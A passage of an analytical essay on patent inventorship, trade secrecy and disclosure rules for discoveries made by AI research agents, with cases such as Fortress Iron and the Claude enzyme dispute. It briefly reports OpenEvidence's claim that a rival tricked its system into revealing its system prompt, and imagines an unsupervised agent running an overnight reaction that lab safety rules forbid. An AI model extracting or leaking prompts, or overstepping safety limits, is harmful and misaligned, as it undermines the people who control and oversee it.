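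商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises an alert from the American law firm Nixon Peabody, which advises patent owners to make sure that every claim has at least one human inventor and to keep prompts specific enough to show that the AI was carrying out a person's instructions. For example, a researcher might give the system genetic data from patients with one cancer and ask it to find genes that meet stated conditions. If she only asks it to find every possible therapy in all the available cancer data, she will need to show creative selection or testing of her own afterward. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* suggests documenting what staff contributed from internal company information or expertise that the AI would not have had.

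The main recommendations differ a lot in how far they would change what happens in the laboratory.

| Practice | Would it change the research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save prompts and outputs | No | The agent works as before |
| Write a conception statement | Only if the person writes it before the agent reports | She would have to commit to a solution of her own |
| Keep rejected options and the reasons | Somewhat | Someone has to understand why the winner is better |
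| Find a human inventor for every claim | Usually not | A lawyer can drop the claims that nobody conceived |
| Give the agent specific instructions | Yes | A person settles more of the answer in advance |
| Have a person test or select the results | Yes | She does work that the agent might have done |
| Have a person alter the output | Yes, but late | The new version may be no better than the old one |
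| Review inventorship before filing | No | The research is over |

The practice that lets people direct the research most can also narrow the agent's search the most. A chemist who fixes the scaffold in advance has a better claim to the molecule, but the agent will never find a better molecule built on a different scaffold. The company loses some of the wide search it bought the agent for.

The advice to find a person for every claim mainly suits the United States, where inventorship depends on the claims. Japan also counts contributions to what the description and drawings disclose, according to *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, and British courts look for the "heart of the invention" in the whole document. A record kept for an American court may therefore document the wrong contributions for courts elsewhere.

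This evidence shows what lawyers tell their clients, not what laboratories do. Many firms may well adopt only the practices that take little effort.

### Who checks, and when

Barnes & Thornburg also advises against stating in an application that AI generated the invention or identified the solution. This is compatible with IPWatchdog's call for candour, because the candid statement stays in the company's files and need not appear in the application. The fullest account of the agent's role is therefore private.

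On 13 November 2024 the legal scholar Henry Perritt asked ChatGPT to design a generative AI system that searches for products that may infringe a patent. He drafted the whole description with AI help and filed it with a declaration explaining how he had used AI. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* reports that the USPTO issued a final rejection on 17 March 2025 because the invention was obvious and not eligible for a patent. The examiner raised no objection about inventorship. Perritt may have contributed enough under the guidance then in force, or the examiner may have been responding to the new administration's AI policy. Either way, his disclosure did not settle how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor.

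So the rule is tested mainly in court, and most patents never get there. When an owner sues, the accused company has good reason to ask who invented the product. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) advises defendants to investigate the use of AI during discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, cite a copyright case in which a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve every ChatGPT conversation log as a sign that chatbots may leave records an opponent can obtain. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, accepts that some of these warnings are real but thinks most misidentify what went wrong, and blames bad channels and bad judgment.

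A challenger must prove that the named person did not conceive the invention, which, as IPWatchdog notes, is impossible if the record is too thin to show who did. The company in version B, where the chemist altered the agent's molecule, therefore has reason to keep all its records, but the company in version A might be safer in court with hardly any record of what its agent did. This is a serious weakness in a rule that its defenders value for accountability.

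Several risks discourage companies from keeping no records. A buyer or licensee can refuse to pay until the owner explains who invented what. If two applicants dispute whether one took the invention from the other, neither benefits from the presumption that a patent is valid. A company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit risks sanctions. A careless record is less dangerous, because a court will cancel a patent for misconduct toward the USPTO only if the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office about something that affected the grant.

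No court has yet struck down a patent because an AI system conceived the invention, and the closest ruling so far concerns people rather than AI. 商傳媒 reported on 14 November 2026 that judges had not yet addressed the USPTO's view of AI as a tool, although its headline suggests they had rejected that view. Nixon Peabody's lawyers expect more defendants to argue that a patent has no human inventor.

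### Fortress Iron

Fortress Iron, which sells railings, owned two patents on pre-assembled cable railing panels. Its owner and an employee had developed the panels with help from a Chinese company that handled quality control. Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang of that company suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. Fortress named only its own people as inventors on the patents. It then sued Digger Specialties, an Indiana competitor, and conceded during the lawsuit that Lin and Huang were co-inventors.

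Under American law, the USPTO can correct such a mistake if everyone involved applies together, or a court can order the correction after giving everyone concerned notice and a hearing. Fortress found Lin and added him, but it could not find Huang, who had left his job years earlier without a forwarding address.

The Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, decided on 2 April 2026, upheld a ruling that both patents were invalid. The judges reasoned that being named as an inventor has legal and financial consequences, so Huang had a right to be heard whether or not he still had a financial stake. Fortress also argued that a patent needs to name only one true inventor. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) quotes the court's reply that the statute saves a patent from such an error "if it can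 be corrected", which implies that an error nobody can correct invalidates the patent.

Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the court to reconsider. The company argued that under Chinese law Huang's rights had belonged to his employer, which had transferred them to Fortress, so he had nothing left to protect except a "right not to be named". Fortress warned that any inventor who joined a competitor could use such a right to destroy a former employer's patent. This seems exaggerated, because the statute requires only a hearing, and a judge could listen to Huang's objection and add his name anyway. Fortress makes a better point about Huang himself, who apparently had no financial reason to care.

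According to a footnote in the petition, Fortress searched again after losing and found Huang. As of 4 May, it was waiting for the USPTO to approve adding his name. National Law Review suggests that an owner who can't find a missing inventor may still be able to apply to have the patent reissued, with a substitute statement in place of the inventor's oath.

### When there is nobody to add

These remedies assume that the patent left out a human inventor. If a court decides that the chemist in version A did not conceive the molecule, removing her name leaves the patent with no inventor, and the company has nobody to put in her place.

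Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* uses *Fortress Iron* to warn people who want ChatGPT recognised as a joint inventor. If it were one, leaving it off a patent would be the same kind of error as leaving off Huang, and the owner could not correct it by naming a machine. Owners therefore have a strong reason to insist that AI is a tool, but that doesn't show that a person conceived the whole invention.

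A team can run into trouble even if one of its members conceived the invention. Suppose three chemists exchange ideas with an agent for a month, and the agent writes most of the notes. IPWatchdog points out that Fortress knew whom to look for, whereas this team's records might not establish which chemist had the idea. Nobody can notify a co-inventor whose status the evidence can't establish. The thin record would also make the patent harder to challenge, so the danger is greatest when testimony is enough to show that the patent lists the wrong inventors but not enough to correct the list.

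Nixon Peabody's lawyers also read *Fortress Iron* as suggesting that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. That prediction goes further than the case, in which the owner had left out a human inventor. The USPTO's withdrawn 2024 guidance told examiners to reject only the affected claims. Still, the risk gives an owner a reason to drop any claim that no person can explain.

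### An experiment that nobody has run

Three researchers at the University of Turin don't want to wait for a lawsuit. In *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, they propose filing test applications to find out how much human contribution is enough:

1. Create inventions with different human shares, from none to all, and make sure that each would otherwise qualify for a patent.
2. File them in several countries, with a description of what the people and the AI did.
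3. Appeal any refusal, so that higher courts have to rule.
4. Work out the threshold from the results.

Each invention has a human share φ between 0 and 1, and the researchers rank the inventions by φ. If patent offices behave consistently, they refuse every invention below some position M in the ranking and accept the rest. A broader version would vary the field and the kind of AI tool instead, which would cover more situations but locate the threshold less precisely.

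The researchers have not filed the applications. They have run only a pilot survey of 23 people on six hypothetical cases, in August 2024. The table gives the percentages who agreed or disagreed that the person should count as the inventor. The rest were neutral.

| What the person did | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot for a folding bicycle that folds as small as possible | 17% | 69% |
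| Then asked for a single frame with a folding fork and chainstays | 30% | 35% |
| Set parameters and ranges for a simulation to improve an air disinfection device | 65% | 13% |
| Also chose the result using additional criteria | 65% | 13% |
| Asked a chatbot to improve an Apple patent on touchscreen gestures | 35% | 44% |
| Then asked for specific changes | 44% | 39% |

The difference between chatbots and simulation is large even for such a small group. The effect of the extra requests is less certain, because each respondent accounts for more than four percentage points and, in the touchscreen example, only two more people agreed after the specific changes. Respondents also weren't necessarily applying the American test. The person running the simulation set the ranges, but the AI found the best values, so she might not have had the final device in mind.

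The full experiment would face a harder problem, because an applicant can't appeal a grant. If an office accepts an invention that was mostly a machine's work, the test produces no court ruling unless somebody challenges the patent. Perritt's application also shows that an examiner can reject an invention for other reasons and never reach inventorship. The design would work better if the team arranged for a partner to challenge any patents granted. Even then, American courts might not set a threshold, because they ask whether a person conceived what the patent claims, not what percentage of the work she did.

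### Credit for the machine, credit for the people

A company that sells AI benefits from showing how much its system can do alone, but if it wants a patent, it also benefits from showing how much people did. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the new system does.

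Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

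This dispute is about scientific credit, and neither side's account has been tested under oath. But a patent court would also want to know whether the agents worked out for themselves what to look for. If they did, the announcement is more impressive and any patent on the result would be harder to defend. If Mestre is right, the agents deserve less credit, and a human inventor would be easier to identify.

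A company can credit both AI and people for the same discovery without contradicting itself. Insilico Medicine presents rentosertib as a drug from generative AI, while its general counsel has stressed the human expertise that went into choosing the best candidates. An agent can do most of the work on a project while a person supplies the idea that a particular patent claim covers. But a company that issues a press release about its agent's independence to attract attention may see a rival's lawyer produce it in court years later. Companies that need patents therefore have a reason to tone down their announcements, which would make the public record of what agents can do less dramatic and perhaps more accurate.

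### Having the idea and watching the agent

Even a rule that ensured every patent named a genuine human inventor would not necessarily keep people in control of research. A person can have the idea for a product without knowing what the agent is doing, setting limits on it or being able to stop it, and can supervise an agent in these ways without having the idea.

If the chemist draws the complete molecule and asks the agent to make it, she is plainly the inventor, even if she goes home and the agent, unsupervised, runs a reaction overnight that the laboratory's safety rules forbid. A safety officer with no opinion about which molecule will work could control the research closely by approving every experiment, reading the logs each hour and halting dangerous reactions. He would still have no claim to the patent, because overseeing an agent isn't conception.

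The inventorship rule can still lead to some supervision as a side effect. A chemist who selects each batch of molecules will see more of what the agent is doing than one who waits for its final report, and the logs a company saves for a patent dispute could also help investigate an accident. But if the company has money for only one more person on the project, patent law gives it a reason to hire a second chemist to improve the molecule rather than a safety officer.

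## Do firms turn to trade secrecy, and does it protect them?

The drug company could instead keep its agent's discoveries secret. Trade secret rights don't depend on who had the idea, so the company wouldn't need to hire a second chemist or take careful notes on who conceived what. Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, describes secrecy as the default protection for what AI systems discover.

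### Secrets without a human maker

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and Congress added the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016. Both require only value, secrecy and reasonable precautions. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) has almost the same requirements. It defines a trade secret holder as any person or company that lawfully controls the information, so a company that runs an agent and restricts access to its reports should qualify without showing who created them. Chen (2026), in *Enterprise Data as Trade Secrets*, finds that trade secret law already covers some kinds of company data in the United States, the EU and China.

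Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* makes the fullest case for protecting secrets that AI systems create. Neither American trade secret statute limits who may create a secret. Unlike the patent and copyright statutes, which rest on a constitutional clause about authors and inventors, trade secret statutes rest on state law and on Congress's power over commerce. Sprankling also thinks a rule protecting only human-created secrets would be unworkable. No office registers trade secrets, so nobody could check where one came from, and owners could easily lie.

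His best argument is that a trade secret doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same thing, whereas critics fear that AI patents could give one company exclusive rights to whatever its machines find. His claim that protection will lead companies to invest in using these secrets commercially is less convincing. It is true of a cheaper way to run a factory, but not of a drug, which rivals can copy once it is on sale.

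Sprankling argues that an AI system shouldn't own the secrets it finds, because it can't license them, guard them or sue over them. A company that owns an agent and uses it internally should own what the agent finds. If the company uses someone else's agent, the contract decides, and a developer that demanded a share would probably lose customers to one that didn't. If the contract doesn't cover ownership, he would give the secret to the user, since the developer usually doesn't know that the user has found anything. He would consider joint ownership only if the developer did much more than provide access. Beck Reed Riden describes him as favouring the owner of the AI system, which is accurate only when the owner is also the user.

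Sprankling knew of no lawsuit over the theft of an AI-generated secret, and Tishler found no reported decision on who owns a secret that an AI system generated autonomously. Hrdy's *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists the protection of AI outputs among the field's major issues.

A company that uses research agents may own secrets it has never noticed, which rarely happens with human researchers. Trade secret statutes don't require an owner to know what its secrets are, but to sue, it must describe them precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge. A Texas federal court rejected a description that amounted to "artificial intelligence," "machine learning" and "proprietary software," according to Beck Reed Riden. A drug company can easily describe a molecule by its structure. It would have more trouble if a departing employee took a year of its research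 agent's logs and a competitor's research then improved, because it would first have to work out which information in the logs was valuable.

### Secrets that pass through the supplier's servers

A company that rents its research agent sends its measurements and receives its results through another company's computers. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (January 2026), a plaintiff representing herself claimed trade secrets in frameworks she had developed using ChatGPT. The court dismissed the claim because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI. She pointed out that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the judge treated ownership and secrecy as separate requirements. So clauses that transfer ownership of output to customers don't protect its secrecy.

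Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?* calls the *Trinidad* decision "thin" and warns against reading too much into it. But IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) pairs it with a second ruling that supports the same conclusion, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a New York judge refused attorney-client privilege for documents that someone had made with a public AI tool.

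Business contracts reduce this risk. Under the usual terms, the supplier promises confidentiality, as an outside laboratory would, and agrees not to train its models on the customer's material. Tishler warns that even expensive individual subscriptions often count as consumer accounts, which lack these promises, and that suppliers typically keep business data for about 30 days to check for abuse. Hrdy argues in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that such tools make secrets only slightly harder to keep, and that companies will adapt as they did to earlier technologies. That seems right for a large drug company with lawyers, but a small laboratory whose chemist pastes results into a personal account could lose a secret without anyone noticing.

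### Where secrecy works

Hrdy's blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) gives the usual reasons for keeping algorithms, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret instead of patenting them. Software on a company's own servers is easy to keep secret. Secrecy can last longer than a patent and avoids the publication of a patent application after 18 months, and patent offices often resist claims to algorithms. She credits the lawyer Ken Corsello with another reason, that a patent on an algorithm outsiders can't readily discover would be hard to enforce, because its owner would struggle to tell whether a rival was using it.

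Anyone can buy a tablet and analyse it, so secrecy doesn't protect a drug once it is on sale. A patent works better because its owner can analyse a rival's tablet just as easily and prove infringement. A company that can't patent a discovery therefore loses most when competitors can work out the discovery from the product.

| What the agent produced | Can the company profit without revealing it? | How rivals' agents weaken secrecy |
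|---|---|---|
| A molecule or battery material on sale | No | Little left to weaken |
| A manufacturing process | Usually | They can propose routes to the same product |
| A list of failed experiments | Yes | They make computational dead ends cheap to repeat, but not laboratory ones |
| Private measurements | Yes | Little, because a rival must still run the tests |
| An algorithm run on the company's servers | Usually | They can infer how it works from its answers |
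| An algorithm in a paper or in readable code that customers receive | No | Little left to weaken |

In the first case, the company can still use secrecy for a while. Few people need to know the molecule's structure before the drug trials begin, and keeping it confidential prevents a rival from starting at the same time. But trials last years and involve hospitals, regulators and published results, so secrecy gives the company a head start at most.

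### Rivals with agents of their own

Reverse engineering and independent discovery are both lawful ways to learn a secret, and both used to be slow. *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) describes how AI tools can now work backward from a program's outputs to its logic with much less information than an expert once needed. AI companies face the same threat. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy (2025) recalls that several panellists laughed when she asked at a 2023 conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. By March 2025, she thought partial reverse engineering of such models had become feasible.

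In the case in her title, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of tricking OpenEvidence's system into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. By late October 2025 OpenEvidence had dropped its claims against Pathway and continued only against Doximity. The dispute tests whether extracting instructions by clever questioning is ordinary reverse engineering or theft.

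Developers rely on contracts as well as the courts. According to Rutgers Law School, Hrdy has shown that companies such as OpenAI forbid reverse engineering in their terms of use, even where trade secret law would allow it. The drug company could put similar terms in its contracts with suppliers and laboratories, but it can't impose them on a competitor that buys the finished drug from a pharmacy.

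Independent discovery may be the greater threat to secret processes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company keeps an improvement to a manufacturing process secret while five competitors look for the same improvement, each with a 4% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, so the company can expect to keep its lead for a little over five years. If agents raise each rival's chance to 20%, the yearly figure becomes 67% and the expected lead shrinks to about a year and a half. A trade secret can therefore be worth much less than a twenty-year patent, even though it has no time limit.

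If one rival finds the same secret process, that rival also has reason to keep it quiet, so the two companies might share the advantage for years. The greater danger is that the rival patents the process. The human-inventor rule offers some protection, because a rival whose agent found the process almost alone would have trouble defending its patent in the United States.

### "Readily ascertainable" by whom?

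Rivals' AI agents can also cause a secret to lose legal protection even if nobody has discovered it. Information isn't a trade secret if others could readily ascertain it by proper means, and American courts usually judge this by the time, effort and expense it would take. Sprankling gives the example of a fireworks company whose list of potential customers counted as a secret partly because its staff had spent hundreds of hours on cold calls. An AI system could now compile a similar list quickly. If courts start to measure by what AI can do, he expects some customer lists, price data and computer code to lose protection.

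The owner has to prove that its information is hard to find. An owner that used a public AI system might have to show that the same system would not readily give a competitor the same answer. Sprankling suggests the owner could point to an unusually long and detailed prompt, or to a system that nobody else can use. Avery Williams, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), similarly distinguishes someone coding in a basement with Claude from a research team with its own specially adapted model. In March he expected a ruling on these questions within about six months.

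Secrecy can fill only part of the gap that patent law leaves. If an ordinary agent could easily find something, an examiner may reject a patent on it as obvious, and a court may decide that it isn't a trade secret either. Tools that appear after the filing date don't make a patented invention obvious, but a trade secret that was safe in 2026 may lose protection in 2029 because agents have improved.

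Laboratory discoveries are safer as trade secrets than the customer lists Sprankling discusses. A rival's agent might suggest the company's successful molecule among thousands of others, but the rival would still have to make and test them to know which one works. That takes time and money, which is what courts look for. Secrecy should therefore protect measurements better than anything an agent can work out from public data. In practice, weak secrets may also survive for years, since a secret loses its legal status only when someone challenges it in court.

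### How jurors react to AI

People's bias against AI may slow the erosion of trade secret protection. In an experiment by Hrdy, Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster, described by Rutgers Law School, survey respondents read about a company that extracted trade secrets from a competitor's website. Of those told that the company had used AI, 73.3% would have held it liable, compared with 60.3% of those told that a team of workers had done the same thing by hand.

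The 13-point gap was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, that implies about 100 or more people in each group, if the groups were equal in size. The odds of a finding of liability were about 1.8 times as high when the company used AI, and the results suggested that jurors might also award higher damages.

The experiment followed the facts of *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about a program that copied insurance quotes from a website in bulk. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought automated copying was more likely to be improper than copying by hand. Whether copying is improper depends partly on whether the owner could have foreseen and prevented it, and a website that is safe from a few people copying by hand may not be safe from a program. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a sensible reading of the law rather than bias.

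Nikhil Pradhan, a lawyer quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, doubts that an experiment can neatly separate the AI label from the conduct, and thinks people may have been expressing a general anxiety about automation. Hrdy told Law360 that juries won't always see AI use as improper and may frown on it partly because it is new. But University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) reports the same preference in a copyright experiment. Participants rated a work as significantly more infringing when they thought an AI had made it, though it was identical to the human-made one.

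For the drug company, the finding mostly applies to rivals that probe its systems or website. It is much less relevant to a rival that buys the drug and analyses it, or whose agent finds the same process from public data, since both are plainly lawful. The finding also doesn't show how jurors would treat a company whose own secret came from an AI. A juror who distrusts AI might care less about protecting a secret that no person worked to create.

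### Do people keep more secrets when they can't get patents?

Supporters of patents for AI-generated inventions often warn that refusing them will lead firms to keep discoveries secret. Goldstein and Holman argue in a Sterne Kessler article that owners should be able to file without an inventor, partly to preserve the incentive to disclose. The best historical evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when some European countries had no patent laws for long periods.

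*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) uses the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, because they list unpatented inventions as well as patented ones. Moser found no evidence that countries with patent laws innovated more, but inventors in countries without them concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. This suggests that without patents, people may choose to work on things they can hide and never make some other discoveries, whereas reformers usually predict that those discoveries would be made and kept secret.

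Moser (2012) later studied more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from 1851 to 1915. Inventors had not patented 89% of the British exhibits in 1851, even though Britain had a patent system. The decision to patent depended mainly on the industry, and in particular on how easily a competitor could reverse engineer the product. Differences between British and American patent law had little effect. Late in the nineteenth century, scientific advances such as the periodic table made chemicals easier to analyse, and chemical inventors shifted toward patents.

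Research agents may weaken secrecy in many industries, as better chemistry did in one. If so, companies will want more patents, which is the reverse of what reformers fear. But the nineteenth-century chemists could turn to patents because they had conceived their inventions. The drug company in version A did not conceive its invention, so it may be left with neither patent nor trade secret protection. The comparison is also limited because the inventors at the Victorian exhibition were individuals who did not run billion-dollar drug trials.

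Modern surveys also show that secrecy is common even where patents are available. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories in 1994 how they protected their inventions. Most industries relied mainly on secrecy and being first to market, and least on patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, found in a much broader national survey covering 2008 to 2015 that companies still rated patents for inventions below trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights.

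These averages can mislead because the 1.4% of companies in the later survey that had patents did 87% of the research and development. A typical company that values secrecy above patents may be a restaurant chain or a small manufacturer, and its answer is weak evidence about a drug developer. Still, the surveys weaken the claim that discoveries become public because of patent law. Companies already keep secret much of what they could patent, so allowing patents on AI-generated inventions would not make all of them public.

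*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) allows a more direct test, because the US Supreme Court's ruling made many software and business-method patents much harder to defend. Acikalin, Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips found that companies whose patents the ruling put at risk patented less afterward, and that the small ones had their employees sign more nondisclosure agreements. This is consistent with some companies replacing patents with secrecy. But a nondisclosure agreement is only a sign of secrecy, and the result may not extend to products such as drugs, which are far harder to hide than software on a company's servers.

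So the warning is probably right for processes, software and data, though companies would keep many of those secret anyway. It is mostly wrong for drugs, battery materials and other products that anyone can analyse, because a company can't profit from them while keeping them secret.

### What companies that use AI have done so far

Nobody has measured whether the human-inventor rule has pushed AI-generated discoveries into secrecy. The effect is hard to measure because a successful secret leaves no public record. The limited evidence comes mainly from companies that do patent.

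In 2025 the legal scholars Janet Freilich and Arti Rai published a study in *Science* of patents from more than 100 companies that develop drugs with AI. According to IPKat, they could not search for AI-discovered molecules directly because even companies devoted to AI usually leave their AI methods out of their patents. They instead looked at patents granted on compounds from companies that market themselves as AI drug developers. They were concerned that these companies patent too early, before doing much testing, which is the opposite of hiding discoveries.

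Insilico, the company behind rentosertib, has patented parts of its AI platform as well as its drug candidates, according to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025). It may still have plenty of secrets, because a company can patent a molecule and publish its trial results while keeping its training data and most of its failed candidates private.

The growth in trade secret lawsuits, which some writers cite as evidence of a shift to secrecy, doesn't show whether firms are hiding discoveries made by agents. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that companies filed more than 1,200 American trade secret cases in a year, while patent litigation has declined. Charles River Associates' *Trade Secret Lit Watch* (2025) counted 36 complaints mentioning artificial intelligence in the first half of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier. But the two examples it highlights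 concern alleged theft of AI technology. Tesla accused a company of taking secrets about its humanoid robot, and OpenEvidence filed two suits over its source code. An increase in such cases shows that AI companies have valuable secrets, and perhaps that their engineers change jobs often.

A better study would compare companies with similar agents in countries with different inventorship rules, such as Germany and Japan. If the warning is right, Japanese companies, which face the stricter rule, should rely more on secrecy for processes than German companies do, with little difference for drugs. Researchers would need confidential surveys to test this, but companies might be reluctant to admit in writing that no employee conceived an invention.

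### The disclosure trap

Even if every country allowed patents on AI-generated inventions, some companies might prefer secrecy because of who now reads patents. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, argues that patent filings have a different audience than they once did and now form the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, extends this concern to medicine, warning that AI could weaken the economic foundation that makes drug discovery possible.

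The danger comes from what Gene Quinn's podcast calls "super-fast followers". These are competitors that quickly analyse published inventions and then pursue related candidates and patents of their own, as Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, describes them. For the molecule story, it could work like this:

1. The drug company files a patent application containing the molecule's structure, how to make it and data on similar compounds.
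2. The patent office publishes the application after 18 months, often before the first patient has taken the drug.
3. A competitor's agent reads it that day, infers which parts of the molecule matter and designs alternatives that the patent doesn't cover.
4. The competitor makes and tests the best ones and files its own application within months.

Competitors have always designed around patented molecules, but the work used to take human chemists much longer. A patent still prevents exact copies, but it doesn't stop a different molecule that hits the same target, and American law makes it hard to claim a whole family of molecules. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to a large class of antibodies because the company had not taught others how to make and use all of them. Claims limited to the molecules a company has made leave an agent more room to design around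 them.

Before filing, the company can use its own agent to search for the alternatives a rival would be likely to try, then test and claim the best of them. But every extra example in the application gives the rival's agent more data. Filing later would shorten the time in which others can exploit the disclosure, but another company might then file first. An applicant that wants protection only in the United States can ask the USPTO not to publish the application unless it grants the patent, but few drug companies would give up patent protection abroad for that.

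No one has yet measured how much time fast followers save or how much income they take from the original company. Foley & Lardner's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection* does show that the practice is becoming routine. It discusses a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that puts patentability and competitor analysis alongside safety when companies choose a target, before they run experiments. A second drug for the same disease can also benefit patients by lowering prices or by helping people the first one didn't.

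The trap is a stronger reason to keep processes secret than to keep drugs secret. A company that patents a cheaper way to make a chemical discloses it to every rival's agent and may never find out who uses it. Fast followers also face the human-inventor rule. If a competitor's agent reads the application, designs the alternative and tests it with little human help, the competitor has as much trouble getting a valid American patent as the company in version A, and as much reason to want one before paying for trials.

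## What each regime lets overseers and the public see

Like competitors, regulators, doctors, safety researchers and the public may read patents, and they may want to know what the drug company's agent discovered, how it did so, and who was responsible. A doctor prescribing the drug cares mostly about the molecule. Someone investigating an accident in the automated laboratory needs to know what the agent did that night and who had allowed it.

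The table sets out what an outsider can learn if the company does no more than each regime requires.

| Regime | What the agent discovered | How it made the discovery | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The product and how to make and use it, normally after 18 months | Usually nothing | The named inventors and the owner, though offices rarely check who had the idea |
| US copyright registration | The text or code, though software owners may deposit only part of the code | Only that AI generated some of the material | The claimed author and owner, with a short account of the person's contribution |
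| Trade secret | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Voluntary publication | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Whatever the company chooses, often more than in a patent | The listed authors |
| Special right | Nothing under the existing EU and Ukrainian rights, which need no filing; a new right could require it | Nothing, unless a new right required it | Nothing, unless a new right required it |

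### What a patent reveals, and when

If the drug company files its application in January 2027, the patent office will normally publish it in July 2028. Outsiders cannot read the application until then. Once it is published, a toxicologist can read how to make the molecule and what the company says the molecule does.

The toxicologist will learn much less about the search. The company may include results for some similar molecules to support a claim to a wider group, but it has no reason to list the 9,800 candidates that the agent never tested. The application also wouldn't mention that the agent ran a forbidden reaction, since that has no bearing on whether the molecule qualifies for a patent.

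Some of the results in a patent may be predictions. American rules let applicants include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out, as long as they don't present them as completed work. An agent could write hundreds of these in an afternoon. By convention, applicants describe prophetic examples in the present tense and real experiments in the past tense, so a reader who misses the difference between "the compound is tested" and "the compound was tested" may mistake a prediction for a measurement.

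### Whether patent offices ask about AI

As of late 2026, no major patent office appears to require applicants to say whether AI helped to make an invention. The United States has the most detailed position. Under the USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), applicants have no general duty to report using AI to invent or to draft the application. They must report it if it is material to patentability, meaning that it bears on whether the office should grant the patent. In a doubtful case, that could include the prompts and the system's outputs.

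Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, makes the same distinction between the information someone learned from the AI and the fact that they used it. Only the information matters for an IDS (information disclosure statement), the form on which applicants list relevant material. If the drug company's agent found an old paper describing almost the same molecule, the company would have to report the paper, but it would not have to hand over all 10,000 of the agent's proposals.

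In another example from the 2024 guidance, a person who works on an application and knows that one of its claims lacks a significant human contribution must tell the USPTO. The example relies on an inventorship test that the office has since withdrawn, but its *Artificial Intelligence Resources* page still lists the guidance as current. Mondaq's *USPTO Reverses Course* similarly interprets the 2025 rules to mean that applicants may have to report facts suggesting that the named person did not conceive the invention.

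If the company in version A, where the chemist only set a goal, complies with this duty, it probably gets no patent. If it stays quiet, its application will probably get through examination, because the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. An examiner can demand information from an applicant but, given that presumption, has little reason to. The risk of staying quiet comes later, in court. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* tells litigators to prepare for claims that a patent owner withheld AI-generated analyses.

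If a company submitted its agent's logs, they would normally become public with the rest of the patent application file. American applicants can file trade secrets under seal and ask for them back if they turn out to be immaterial. Even so, a company with valuable logs will want to submit as few as possible.

Other offices ask for more detail about AI, but only when the invention itself consists of AI technology. Mondaq's *2026 EPO Guidelines* reports that applicants to the European Patent Office must describe mathematical methods and training data in enough detail for a skilled person to use them. China tightened its requirements from January 2026, asking for more about models and their training, according to Mathys & Squire (2025). Both rules would apply if the company patented its agent, but not if it patented the molecule.

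Patent applications filed in China since 1 January 2026 must also include an identity number and nationality for every inventor, according to McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff's *CNIPA Implements Inventor ID Requirement*. The number doesn't show what each person contributed, but it could help an office notice a chemist named on 400 inventions in one year, which would be a good reason to ask how she made them.

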